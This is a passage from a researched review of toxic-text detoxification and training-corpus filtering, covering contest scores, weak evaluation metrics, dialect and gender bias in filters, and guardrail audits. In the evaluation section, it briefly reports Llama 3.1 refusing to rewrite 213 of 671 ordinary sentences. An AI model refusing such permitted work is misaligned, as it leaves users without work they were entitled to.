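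The winner's score of 0.685 is less impressive than it looks, because leaving every toxic sentence unchanged already scores 0.475. Human rewrites score 0.854, so the winner closed 55% of the gap between leaving the text unchanged and matching human rewrites. In the new languages, it closed 44%.

### Why low-resource languages lag

The same calculation for single languages reveals large differences. Each row uses the best system for that language.

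| Language | Training pairs supplied | Copied text | Best system | Human rewrites | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 0.353 | 0.742 | 0.822 | 83% |
| Ukrainian | Yes | 0.442 | 0.800 | 0.899 | 78% |
| French | No | 0.447 | 0.802 | 0.905 | 78% |
| Spanish | Yes | 0.566 | 0.719 | 0.863 | 52% |
| Chinese | Yes | 0.477 | 0.618 | 0.850 | 38% |
| Tatar | No | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.825 | 34% |
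| Hebrew | No | 0.425 | 0.531 | 0.772 | 31% |
| Hinglish | No | 0.419 | 0.511 | 0.781 | 25% |
| Amharic | Yes | 0.461 | 0.491 | 0.742 | 11% |

Some of this depends on the scoring. The organisers also used a language model as a judge. By its scores, the best system closed 72% of the gap in Amharic, and the best systems in Hebrew scored higher than the human rewrites. Amharic, Tatar and Hinglish still trailed English by a wide margin.

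A shortage of training pairs explains only part of the lag. Ukrainian and Amharic had 400 pairs each, but models did far better in Ukrainian, which is closely related to Russian, a language with more than 12,000 pairs. Amharic has no close relative among the training languages, and multilingual models have trained on much less Amharic text. Models did well in French without any French pairs, probably because they had trained on Spanish and English. El Attar and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026. Their best model scored higher in French and Italian, which it had not trained on, than in most of the languages it had trained on.

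Chinese has no spaces between words, which makes it harder to match a sentence against a word list. Hinglish has no fixed spelling, so a list will miss many variants of the same insult.

One of the organisers' baselines translated each sentence into English, rewrote it with English tools and translated it back. It scored 0.342 in the new languages, well below the 0.482 for leaving the text unchanged.

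Word lists are more useful. In *Team The Toxinators 2000 at TextDetox CLEF 2025/Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, Totok, Ermolaev and colleagues (2025) removed listed words from sentences before passing them to mT0. This raised the score from 0.580 to 0.617 in Tatar, the best in the contest for that language, and from 0.582 to 0.644 in Japanese. Deleting the listed words without using mT0 scored 0.573 in Tatar, almost as much as mT0 alone.

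But a list of toxic words doesn't account for how a speaker means them. In Tatar, calling somebody a dog is an insult, but Totok and colleagues cite a sentence in which "dog" expresses admiration for how skilfully somebody solved a problem. Deleting the word would remove part of the compliment.

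## Judging whether a rewrite kept the meaning

Deleting "dog" from the Tatar compliment leaves a polite sentence that shares nearly all its words with the original, so the rewrite could easily pass an automatic test. Researchers depend on such tests because a contest can produce thousands of rewrites, and paying people to read them all is slow and expensive.

### The joint score

Most tests give each rewrite three scores between 0 and 1:

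- Non-toxicity comes from a toxicity classifier that reads only the rewrite. Some tests use the classifier's probability that the text is harmless, and others use a plain 1 or 0.
- Similarity compares the rewrite with the original. A program turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers, and calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction.
- Fluency measures whether the rewrite reads naturally. It comes either from a grammar classifier or from a comparison with a person's rewrite of the same sentence.

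The joint score multiplies the three for each sentence and then averages the results:

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} T_i \times S_i \times F_i,$$

where $T_i$, $S_i$ and $F_i$ are the non-toxicity, similarity and fluency of rewrite $i$, and $n$ is the number of sentences.

The joint score depends on whether the scores are multiplied before or after averaging. Suppose a system leaves one insult unchanged and turns another into a remark about the weather. The first output might score 0 for non-toxicity and 1 for similarity, and the second the reverse. The system averages 0.5 on both measures, but multiplying the two scores for each output before averaging gives a joint score of 0, because neither output is both non-toxic and similar in meaning to the original.

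Within a single sentence, a high score on one measure can still make up for a low score on another. A rewrite that scores 1.0 for non-toxicity, 0.6 for similarity and 0.95 for fluency gets a joint score of 0.57. One that scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 gets 0.65, so it ranks higher even though it is more toxic. A site for children might prefer the first, while the complaints desk at the water office would want the second. The joint score can't reflect either preference, because a 10% fall in any of the three scores lowers the product by 10%.

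Systems with the same average score can also fail in different ways. One system might score 0.65 on every sentence, while another rewrites 65 sentences out of 100 perfectly and ruins the other 35.

### One system that cleans and one that preserves

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, compared several systems on 671 sentences from ParaDetox, the English collection of toxic sentences and human rewrites. The table gives the systems' scores as percentages. YOPO is a small language model whose developers used training to find its best prompt.

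| Rewrites by | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetoxLLM | 95.4 | 59.2 | 97.6 | 54.7 |
| YOPO | 82.3 | 89.4 | 87.0 | 62.6 |
| Yu and colleagues' best model | 96.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 | 69.6 |
| People | 95.5 | 77.3 | 88.2 | 65.4 |

DetoxLLM removes toxicity well but loses much of the original, while YOPO keeps more of the original but removes less toxicity. YOPO's joint score is eight points higher even though it left almost four times as many sentences toxic, so the last column alone is not enough to compare them.

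The similarity figures probably exaggerate how much meaning DetoxLLM loses. It tends to reword whole sentences, which lowers similarity even when the meaning survives, and it was trained on different data from the data used in this test.

Similarity also explains most of the model's surprising lead over people in the last two rows. Yu and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms human annotators, but it leads by only half a point or less on non-toxicity and fluency, compared with five points on similarity. They trained the model with a reward for non-toxicity and similarity, which is almost exactly what the test measures. The annotators were trying to write a good sentence, and may have changed more words to do it.

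### How the scores go wrong

Similarity scores tend to be high when two sentences share words. Consider two rewrites of the complaint about the water office:

- "The staff at the water office billed me twice in March and have answered my letter."
- "I got two bills in March, and nobody at the water office has replied to my letter."

The first rewrite shares 14 of its 16 words with the original but reverses one of the two complaints. The second shares only 9 of its 17 words but keeps both complaints.

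Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, built a test of this weakness. For each sentence, they produced one rewrite that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another that stayed close to the original wording but contained an error. Three people rated how well each rewrite preserved the content. The table shows how closely four automatic measures correlated with those ratings on the toxic sentences. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative correlation means the measure tended to score rewrites higher when people rated them lower.

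| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases | −0.45 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | −0.13 |
| BLEURT, a learned similarity model | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 70B, a language model asked for a grade | 0.72 |

The correlation for cosine similarity is not significantly different from zero, which is still a poor result for the standard measure of meaning. But the test contains only 50 rewrites of toxic sentences, which the researchers wrote to expose the flaw. Cosine similarity had an average correlation of 0.62 on the output of real rewriting systems for other tasks, such as making text more formal. This is probably because successful rewrites in those datasets happened to stay close to the original. The measure can therefore work for systems that change little and fail for those that reword freely or make small factual mistakes.

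Toxicity classifiers have a different weakness. They score the rewrite without comparing it to the original, so a vague sentence can get a perfect score. Yu and colleagues gave language models sample rewrites as a guide. In one, the original claims that the Catholic Church welcomes unrepentant rapists more readily than married gay people, and the rewrite is "The church is full of unrighteous people". The rewrite is milder, but it drops the accusation about how the church treats gay people.

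A refusal can pass as non-toxic even though it keeps none of the original meaning. With five examples in its prompt, Llama 3.1 refused to rewrite 213 of the 671 sentences. Yu and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so the model's non-toxicity score was 66%. If they had counted them as harmless text, the score would have been 98%.

### Agreement with human judges

The case for automatic scores depends on how well they agree with human scores, and early results were discouraging. In *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two for detoxification. The automatic scores also tended to be less reliable for better systems, which is where reliability matters most in a contest.

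A larger study, *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025), found similar problems in nine languages. It compared several versions of the joint score with native speakers' judgments of 16,600 rewrites from the 2024 TextDetox contest. In every language, the version the contest had used agreed least with those judgments.

Much of the trouble came from measuring fluency. The 2024 contest used ChrF, which counts the short runs of characters that a rewrite shares with a human version. ChrF had almost no correlation with people's fluency ratings in five languages, including English. A fluent rewrite can easily use different words from the human version. According to *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025), the 2025 contest switched to xCOMET, a model from machine translation research. Protasov and colleagues found that scores from models of this type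 matched people's ratings more closely, though the match was still weak in German and Hindi.

Their results for meaning seem to contradict the test by Pauli and colleagues. Plain cosine similarity between the original and the rewrite matched human judgments better than the other embedding measures in five of the nine languages. Combined with similarity to a human rewrite, it beat every untrained language-model judge in six. But similarity works best in the conditions they tested, where the rewrites came from contest systems, many of which made small edits, and the judges answered only yes or no to whether the meaning had survived.

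The study also shows that no judge is best at everything. GPT-4.1-mini did well on toxicity in all nine languages, while Llama 3.3 was the best judge of fluency in four. Most of the improved measures need a human rewrite for comparison, which is available for every sentence in a contest but not on a site that rewrites live comments.

### Turning anger into politeness

A rewrite that keeps every fact can still hide the writer's anger, as a polite version of the water office complaint would. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that turns an abusive complaint about a slow delivery into a courteous enquiry and so misleads the support agent.

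To measure this, researchers built ToxiRewriteCN, a set of 1,556 Chinese examples. Each contains a toxic text, a civil rewrite that keeps the emotion, and labels for the toxic words. A language model drafted the rewrites, and three native speakers corrected them. The dataset leaves out hate speech and personal attacks. After the researchers filtered the source texts for suitability, 5,132 remained, and the annotators discarded 2,856 of these as too toxic to rewrite.

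They then asked 17 language models to rewrite the examples, and a classifier labelled each result toxic, neutral or polite. A neutral rewrite removes the abuse but keeps the emotion.

| Model | Still toxic | Neutral | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.3% | 67.2% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.6% | 62.0% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9% | 57.8% | 21.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 38.5% | 56.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% | 43.4% | 21.5% |

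OpenAI's o1 rarely made angry messages polite, but it left more than a third of them toxic. DeepSeek-R1 removed more toxicity but made about one message in five polite. Llama 3 8B did badly both at removing toxicity and at keeping the anger, so the problem is partly a lack of ability. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

The usual similarity score would hardly have revealed the difference, because it stayed between 92% and 96% for all 17 models while the share of polite rewrites ranged from 5% to 22%. The share of rewrites that passed a toxicity classifier varied much more than similarity, from 68% to 88%. A score combining the two would therefore rank models largely by toxicity, and a model could rank higher by making customers sound satisfied.

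Wang and colleagues showed annotators 100 pairs of rewrites, each with one neutral and one polite version, and asked which better preserved the writer's intent. The annotators noticed the change in tone and chose the neutral version 79 times. This result doesn't show which version a support agent would rather receive. The classifier learned the difference between neutral and polite from the same dataset, so its outputs largely reflect the judgment of three annotators.

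### Chronis's objection

In *NLP as language ideology*, Gabriella Chronis (2026) argues that this kind of loss follows from how researchers define the task. According to Chronis, detoxification concentrates on a sentence's referential content (the things it refers to and what it claims about them) and neglects three other functions of language. The expressive function conveys the speaker's feelings. The poetic function depends on the form of the words, as in a rhyme or a well-timed joke. The social-indexical function signals who the speaker is and how they relate to the listener, as a dialect or a friendly insult does.

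Rewriting the African American English sentence "I saw his ass yesterday" as "I saw him yesterday" keeps the reference intact and sharply lowers Perspective's toxicity score, and the result would probably pass a grammar classifier. The only loss is the speaker's dialect, which the usual joint score does not measure.

Chronis traces the neglect to how the technology industry writes about toxicity. The industry contrasts civil, healthy and rational speech with toxic, unhealthy and emotional speech, so its ideal speaker is someone who debates rationally in a regulated public forum. Chronis adds that the category of toxicity may reinforce exclusionary norms of "white maleness" and encourage online behaviour that profits the platforms that shaped the task.

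The central claim is well supported. The three standard scores don't measure feeling or identity, ToxiRewriteCN shows that models lose feeling when they rewrite, and the audits of detectors show a bias against one dialect. The claims about maleness and profit need other evidence, because the examples Chronis uses from a detoxification dataset can show that rewrites drop expressions of feeling and identity, but not who benefits.

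The objection is much weaker when the writer or the reader chooses the rewrite. Every successful rewrite discards something, so it matters a good deal who decides what to discard. Protasov and colleagues say that detoxification tools should offer suggestions and leave the final decision to the user. A writer who sees a suggested rewrite knows why they swore and can reject it. A reader who asks for rewrites has chosen to do without the original style. Losing the expressive function of a slur is also not a defect in a rewrite, because what a slur mostly does is express contempt.

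This reply applies to drafting aids and to filters that readers switch on for themselves. It does not apply when a site overwrites people's posts or a developer rewrites a training corpus, because the writers then have no say and may never find out. Even suggestions can put pressure on speakers of one dialect if a biased detector repeatedly prompts them to rephrase. Dang and D'Elia (2025), whose system won the 2025 contest, worry that detoxification could silence marginalised people who voice dissent on social networks.

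### A checking procedure

Before relying on a rewriter, a practitioner can test it on a sample of the comments it will actually handle.

1. List what has to survive in each comment. Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, tells one of the program's rewriting prompts to protect names, facts, negations, degrees of certainty and requests. The strength of the writer's feeling and any dialect belong on the list too.

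2. Set minimum scores for meaning and fluency, and reject any rewrite below them before comparing toxicity. AMEND uses 0.72 for meaning and 0.70 for fluency, with a language model as the judge, and accepts no rewrite if every candidate fails. These figures come from a small experiment with one model on English sentences, so a site should set its own minimums using rewrites that people have judged.

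3. Test for contradictions and omissions separately. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a model that checks whether a rewrite contradicts the original. Such a check should catch "have answered my letter". It would miss "I have some concerns about the water office", which contradicts nothing, so the practitioner also has to check that each item on the list is still there.

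4. Have people who know the writers' dialect read a random sample of originals and rewrites side by side, and ask them about facts, feeling and voice in separate questions. Comments by or about minority groups need their own samples. If 200 pairs contain no serious loss, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%.

5. Report the three scores separately alongside the joint score, count refusals and blank outputs as failures, and include the scores for leaving every comment unchanged.

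## Filtering a training corpus and counting what was removed

Developers usually remove toxic text from a training corpus by deleting whole pages, and few publish what they deleted. This makes the losses harder to check than those in a rewritten comment, which an editor can compare with the original. Most of what outsiders know comes from a few corpora released in both filtered and unfiltered versions, and from researchers who rebuilt the filters and ran them on fresh web pages.

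### The steps, and who uses them

A typical set of filters has four steps:

1. Block web addresses. A program drops every page from sites on a blocklist. A common one, the UT1 list, covers categories such as adult sites, malware and fake news.
2. Drop pages with listed words. In the strictest version, one listed word anywhere on a page is enough.
3. Score the rest with a toxicity classifier, and drop what scores above a threshold.
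4. Apply a quality filter. This is usually another classifier, trained to tell sources that the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia, from random web pages. The developer keeps the pages that most resemble the good sources.

The order of the filtering steps varies. *Mangosteen* (2025), which adapts the method behind the open corpus Dolma to Thai, lists language identification, quality filters, removal of duplicates and then content filters. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model, orders the steps to save the most computation, so that filters requiring more computation run on less text.

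Blocklists of web addresses and quality filters are common in recent open corpora. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that blocklists were used for FineWeb, a large open corpus, and for Meta's Llama 3. Dolma's makers used classifiers for hate and sexual content. Word lists are now less common, and *From Data to Device* describes the best-known one as an optional step.

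Quality filters now remove far more text than toxicity filters do. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the web pages used to train the open model OLMo 2 are the top-scoring 10% of a collection that had already been deduplicated and passed through simpler filters. *FLUX* (2026) names the two sources used to train the classifier that chose them: a set of instructions and answers written largely by language models, and a Reddit forum for simple explanations. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) cites work on another corpus, Nemotron-CC, in which developers stopped applying older rule-based filters to pages that a classifier had already selected. They kept more text, and the model did no worse.

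A quality score can also serve as a content filter. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, fixed the score of adult and gambling pages at 0, however well written they were. A gentler use of such scores is to repeat good pages more often in training, which *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) did in addition to filtering.

Commercial developers disclose much less. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found no description of harm filtering for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and several others. These developers may well have filtered their text without saying so. Google's report on its Gemma models says only that the company used rules and classifiers to remove "harmful or low-quality content".

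### What a word list removed from C4

The best-documented losses come from C4, a corpus Google researchers made from an April 2019 snapshot of the web. They dropped every page containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues recreated the corpus with and without this step.

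Filtering with the list cut the corpus by 7.6%, from 395 million pages to 365 million, but cut the number of tokens by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Removing every page with even one listed word therefore disproportionately removes long documents, such as medical guides and court reports.

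Dodge and colleagues checked which dialects the list affected, using the same vocabulary-based dialect model as the audits of toxicity detectors. The list removed 42% of the pages that the model classed as African American English (AAE) and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for white-aligned English. AAE pages made up 0.07% of the remaining pages.

Dodge and colleagues also sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen of the groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law, politics, religion or baby care. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned races or ethnic groups. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned lesbians or gay people, 22% of those mentioning lesbians and 36% of those mentioning gay people were neither offensive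 nor sexual, and several discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage. The rest, which were the majority, were the kind of offensive or sexual pages the list was meant to remove.

The dialect figures need more caution. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, repeated the count with the same dialect model and found that the list cut the number of pages labeled AAE from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%. They then asked three native speakers to read 1,054 of the pages. The speakers found features of AAE in fewer than half of the pages at every level of the model's confidence, and in only 23% where its confidence was at least 90%. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

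The 42% is therefore the loss among pages with vocabulary typical of AAE, and the loss among pages that Black Americans wrote in their own dialect could be higher or lower. Deas and colleagues separately counted 17 grammatical constructions of the dialect, such as the missing "is" in "he running", and all of them became rarer after the word-list step.

Keeping more of these pages would not necessarily represent the dialect's speakers better. The three readers judged that 51% of the C4 texts that did contain AAE features were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. About 12% of the pages that the model classed as AAE overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics.

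### Whose writing a quality filter favours

A quality filter is harder to inspect than a word list, because the text it favors depends on the sources its developers chose as examples of good writing. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested the filter OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. They trained a classifier to distinguish 240 million words of books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit from 240 million words of ordinary web text. The classifier then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Each score estimated the probability that an article was "high quality".

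Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated places scored higher. With other factors held constant, the predicted score rose by 1 percentage point with each doubling of local home values. It was 5.9 points higher where every adult had a degree than where none did, and 6.9 points lower in a wholly rural county than in a wholly urban one.

Consider two public schools of the same size. One is in a wholly urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees, and the other is in a wholly rural one, where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. The predicted gap is

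$$6.9 + 0.4 \times 5.9 + 2 \times 1.0 \approx 11.3 \text{ percentage points.}$$

This could decide whether many borderline articles stay in the corpus. But all the factors in the analysis together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered more, with an opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

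The score also had little to do with other ideas of quality. Articles from unreliable news sites scored about as well as those from reliable ones. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored worse than fan fiction. For essays from an English test, the question the student answered predicted the score far better than the examiner's grade did.

Today's quality filters learn from different examples, so these particular preferences may not carry over, but the bias against AAE seems widespread. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages from both dialects, and 13 were more likely to remove the AAE pages. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so using a formal reference source does not always disadvantage AAE. Deas and colleagues chose the pages using the same unreliable dialect model.

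### Seven filters on the same web pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared filters by counting which people's names they removed. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 web crawl, found the names of people in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. The average sample had 128,000 mentions of people. In the table, "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

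| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's hate speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, an open classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
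| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men, although Perspective's rates were nearly equal. Subject matter explains part of the difference. Among Western women, the occupation these filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common in the sample. A developer may want to remove those sentences, but nobody checked how many of the other removed sentences were harmless. The comparison covers only people notable enough for a Wikidata entry.

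Different filters remove different kinds of harmful text. C4's list mostly caught sexual words, while the Hatebase list caught words related to racism and misogyny, along with harmless phrases such as "married to". Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged.

Quality filters were a poor substitute for toxicity filters. The one based on popular pages kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that another filter had flagged as harmful, so the share of flagged sentences in the corpus would rise by about a quarter. The Wikipedia filter also removed flagged text at a lower rate than other text. A developer who relies on a quality filter to clean a corpus could therefore increase the proportion of toxic text in it.

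### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

Text that passes a training-data filter can still be flagged later by guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's requests and answers. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested whether filters and guardrails flag the same groups. They compared four filters with three guardrails (Llama Guard from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba and the academic model MD-Judge) on 102,727 web pages. They searched for gender and nationality terms as well as named people.

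The table shows how often each system flagged a sentence, among the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. It leaves out HateBERT, a classifier that flagged under 1% of sentences for every group.

| Group mentioned | Hatebase | C4's word list | Dolma's classifier | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 5.7% | 48.5% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
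| Transgender people | 3.5% | 76.8% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 6.0% | 47.3% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 6.0% | 61.4% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Non-binary people | 5.4% | 66.9% | 18.6% | 18.9% | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Central Americans | 0.2% | 99.3% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |
| Western Europeans | 15.1% | 46.4% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |

C4's list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often than mentions of cisgender people and men. But two of the guardrails flagged mentions of non-binary people less often than mentions of men, and the slur list flagged mentions of Western Europeans most often. The figures for Central Americans are so close to 100% that many of the sentences may come from one type of page, such as pornographic advertising.

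These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they are not removal rates. Suppose the four filters together flag 2% of all sentences about cisgender people and 1% of those about transgender people. C4's list would then remove 0.97% of the first group (48.5% of 2%) and 0.77% of the second (76.8% of 1%), reversing the order in the table. The audit shows which systems flag text about which groups, but not how much of each group's text a corpus loses.

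Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it gave practical information, such as a description of how doctors examine warts, which Dolma's classifier had flagged.

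Those percentages probably exaggerate how often the filters are wrong, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Flags on such sentences are more likely to be mistakes than flags on which every system agrees. The students agreed on 85% of the decisions. They found advertisements for sex work especially difficult, and cited them both as sexual commodification to remove and as a visible occupation to keep.

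### Two more careful filters

Arnett and colleagues designed a filter for Common Corpus, a collection made up largely of old, out-of-copyright books and newspapers. Ordinary tools do badly on this material. An existing classifier flagged capital letters and words such as "army", and in one set of historical newspapers every use of "bitch" that they found referred to a female animal. There is also much less out-of-copyright text than web text, so each wrong deletion removes a larger share of what is available.

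They had Llama 3.1 score two million passages from 0 to 3 for violence and for bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion and disability. They then used part of this material to train a small classifier, Celadon, which is about 40 times faster. The total of its five scores decides what happens to a passage:

- With a total of up to 3, and no single score of 3, the passage stays as it is.
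- With a total of 4 to 6, or a single score of 3 and nothing else, Llama adds a content warning that explains the problem.
- With a total of 7 or more, Llama rewrites the passage.

This keeps text that a word list would delete, and a warning leaves the historical wording intact. But because the scores are added up, severe text can total less than milder text. A call to kill the members of one religion could score 3 for religion and 3 for violence. It would total 6 and get only a warning, while a passage with milder prejudice of four kinds could reach 8 and be rewritten.

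Rewriting is also risky for historical text. Arnett and colleagues report that when a passage contains only a toxic belief, Llama rewrites it to oppose that belief. A model could then learn that an 1850s newspaper argued for racial equality when it had argued against it. The scores also had little human checking, since people annotated only 15 passages to guide the prompt.

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, tried to remove harmful opinions whatever words they use. They wrote short "trigger phrases" that sum up the views they wanted to remove, such as "Social justice warriors hate the white race." For each page, a language model calculates how likely each phrase would be as the next sentence after the page's opening. The page's score is

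$$s(d) = \max_t \log p(t \mid d),$$

where $d$ is the opening of the page and $t$ is a trigger phrase. If a racist slogan would be an unsurprising continuation, the page probably expresses similar views, so a high score leads to removal. A developer can target a new kind of propaganda by writing another phrase.

With a threshold of −4.0, the method removed 3.7% of a corpus already filtered with a word list. Eleven colleagues read samples of the pages it proposed to remove and to keep. They judged 9.4% of the proposed removals harmful, compared with 0.7% of the pages to be kept, so the method found harmful pages far better than chance. But they judged 83% of the proposed removals harmless. Another 6% explained or argued against harmful views, and these are among the most useful pages for teaching a model about the subject.

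The method reads only the first few hundred tokens of a page, and smaller language models could not reliably find the relevant pages. Newer models might do much better. Ngo and colleagues also warn that a government or company could write trigger phrases to remove its critics' views.

### How to audit a filter

A developer can measure these losses before training a model. This requires labelled samples of both removed and kept pages, because the removed pages alone show which kinds of text the filter removed, but not what share of each kind.

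In an invented example, a filter removes 800,000 pages, or 8%, from a corpus of 10 million. The developer draws 5,000 removed pages and 5,000 kept pages at random, and people label each page by dialect, topic and the groups it mentions. Each removed page in the sample stands for 160 removed pages in the corpus, and each kept page stands for 1,840 kept pages.

| Label | In removed sample | In kept sample | Estimated pages removed | Estimated pages before filtering | Removal rate |
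|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 5,000 | 5,000 | 800,000 | 10,000,000 | 8% |
| Written in AAE | 100 | 10 | 16,000 | 34,400 | 47% |
| Mentions gay or lesbian people | 300 | 50 | 48,000 | 140,000 | 34% |
| About health | 400 | 250 | 64,000 | 524,000 | 12% |
| About local sport | 50 | 300 | 8,000 | 560,000 | 1% |

Health pages are four times as common in the removed sample as pages in African American English (AAE), but the filter removes AAE pages at almost four times the rate of health pages. A developer who looked only at the removed pages would probably worry about the health pages instead of the AAE pages.

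The AAE estimate is also the least certain, because it depends on only 10 kept pages. From chance variation in that count alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 64%. The developer can narrow this range by using a dialect model to find more candidate pages and asking speakers of the dialect to confirm them. The check by Deas and colleagues shows why speakers need to confirm them.

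A high removal rate could mean that a group's pages were more toxic, so the labellers should also mark which removed pages were harmless. Suppose they mark 70 of the 100 removed AAE pages and 3,000 of all 5,000 removed pages as harmless, and that every kept page is harmless. The filter then removes 38% of harmless AAE pages, compared with 5% of harmless pages overall. Because both rates count only harmless pages, the developer can't attribute the difference to more abuse in the group's pages.

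The developer should repeat the count for each step, since a blocklist, a word list and a quality filter need different fixes. Counting tokens as well as pages would show whether a filter mainly removes long documents, as C4's word list does.

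## Choosing how strictly to filter, or whether to rewrite, a training corpus

To measure how removing text changes a model, researchers train several models on differently treated versions of the same text and compare the results. Counting what a filter removed does not show this effect. Each version needs its own training run, so nearly all of these models are much smaller than the ones behind today's chatbots.

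### Strict and loose filters compared

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. For some, they scored every page of C4 with Perspective and removed pages that scored above a threshold. For others, they applied a quality filter that Google had used for its PaLM model. This filter favours text resembling Wikipedia and books. Their copy of C4 had not gone through the usual word-list filter.

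They gave each model prompts likely to elicit abusive text and scored its output with Perspective. They also trained each model further on labelled examples, then tested how well it recognised toxic text and answered general questions. The table shows average changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

| Treatment of C4 | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
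|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity threshold 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity threshold 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic pages removed | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Loose quality filter | 91% | +7.3% | −0.1% | +2.5% |
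| Strict quality filter | 46% | +9.6% | +1.8% | +0.7% |

Toxicity filtering reduced toxic output but made the models worse at recognising toxicity, especially when the filter was strict. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 cut toxic output by another 15 points and recognition by 0.7 points, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 cut them by another 17 and 3.4 points. Nearly all of the 3.4-point loss was in recognising hate speech that people had written to fool detectors, which is where moderators most need help. A loose threshold of 0.95 did not reduce toxic output.

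C4's word list did worse than the Perspective classifier. The list removed 21% of the text and cut toxic output by 26%, while filtering at a Perspective threshold of 0.7 removed 14% of the text and cut toxic output by nearly as much.

Quality filtering generally made models better at recognizing toxic text and answering questions, but they also wrote more toxic text. Books may be part of the reason, since they score high on quality but contain a lot of profanity and sex. When Longpre and colleagues removed books from the Pile, a corpus with 22 sources, toxic output fell by 6%. But removing the highest-quality web pages from C4 raised toxic output by 10%, so books can't be the whole explanation.

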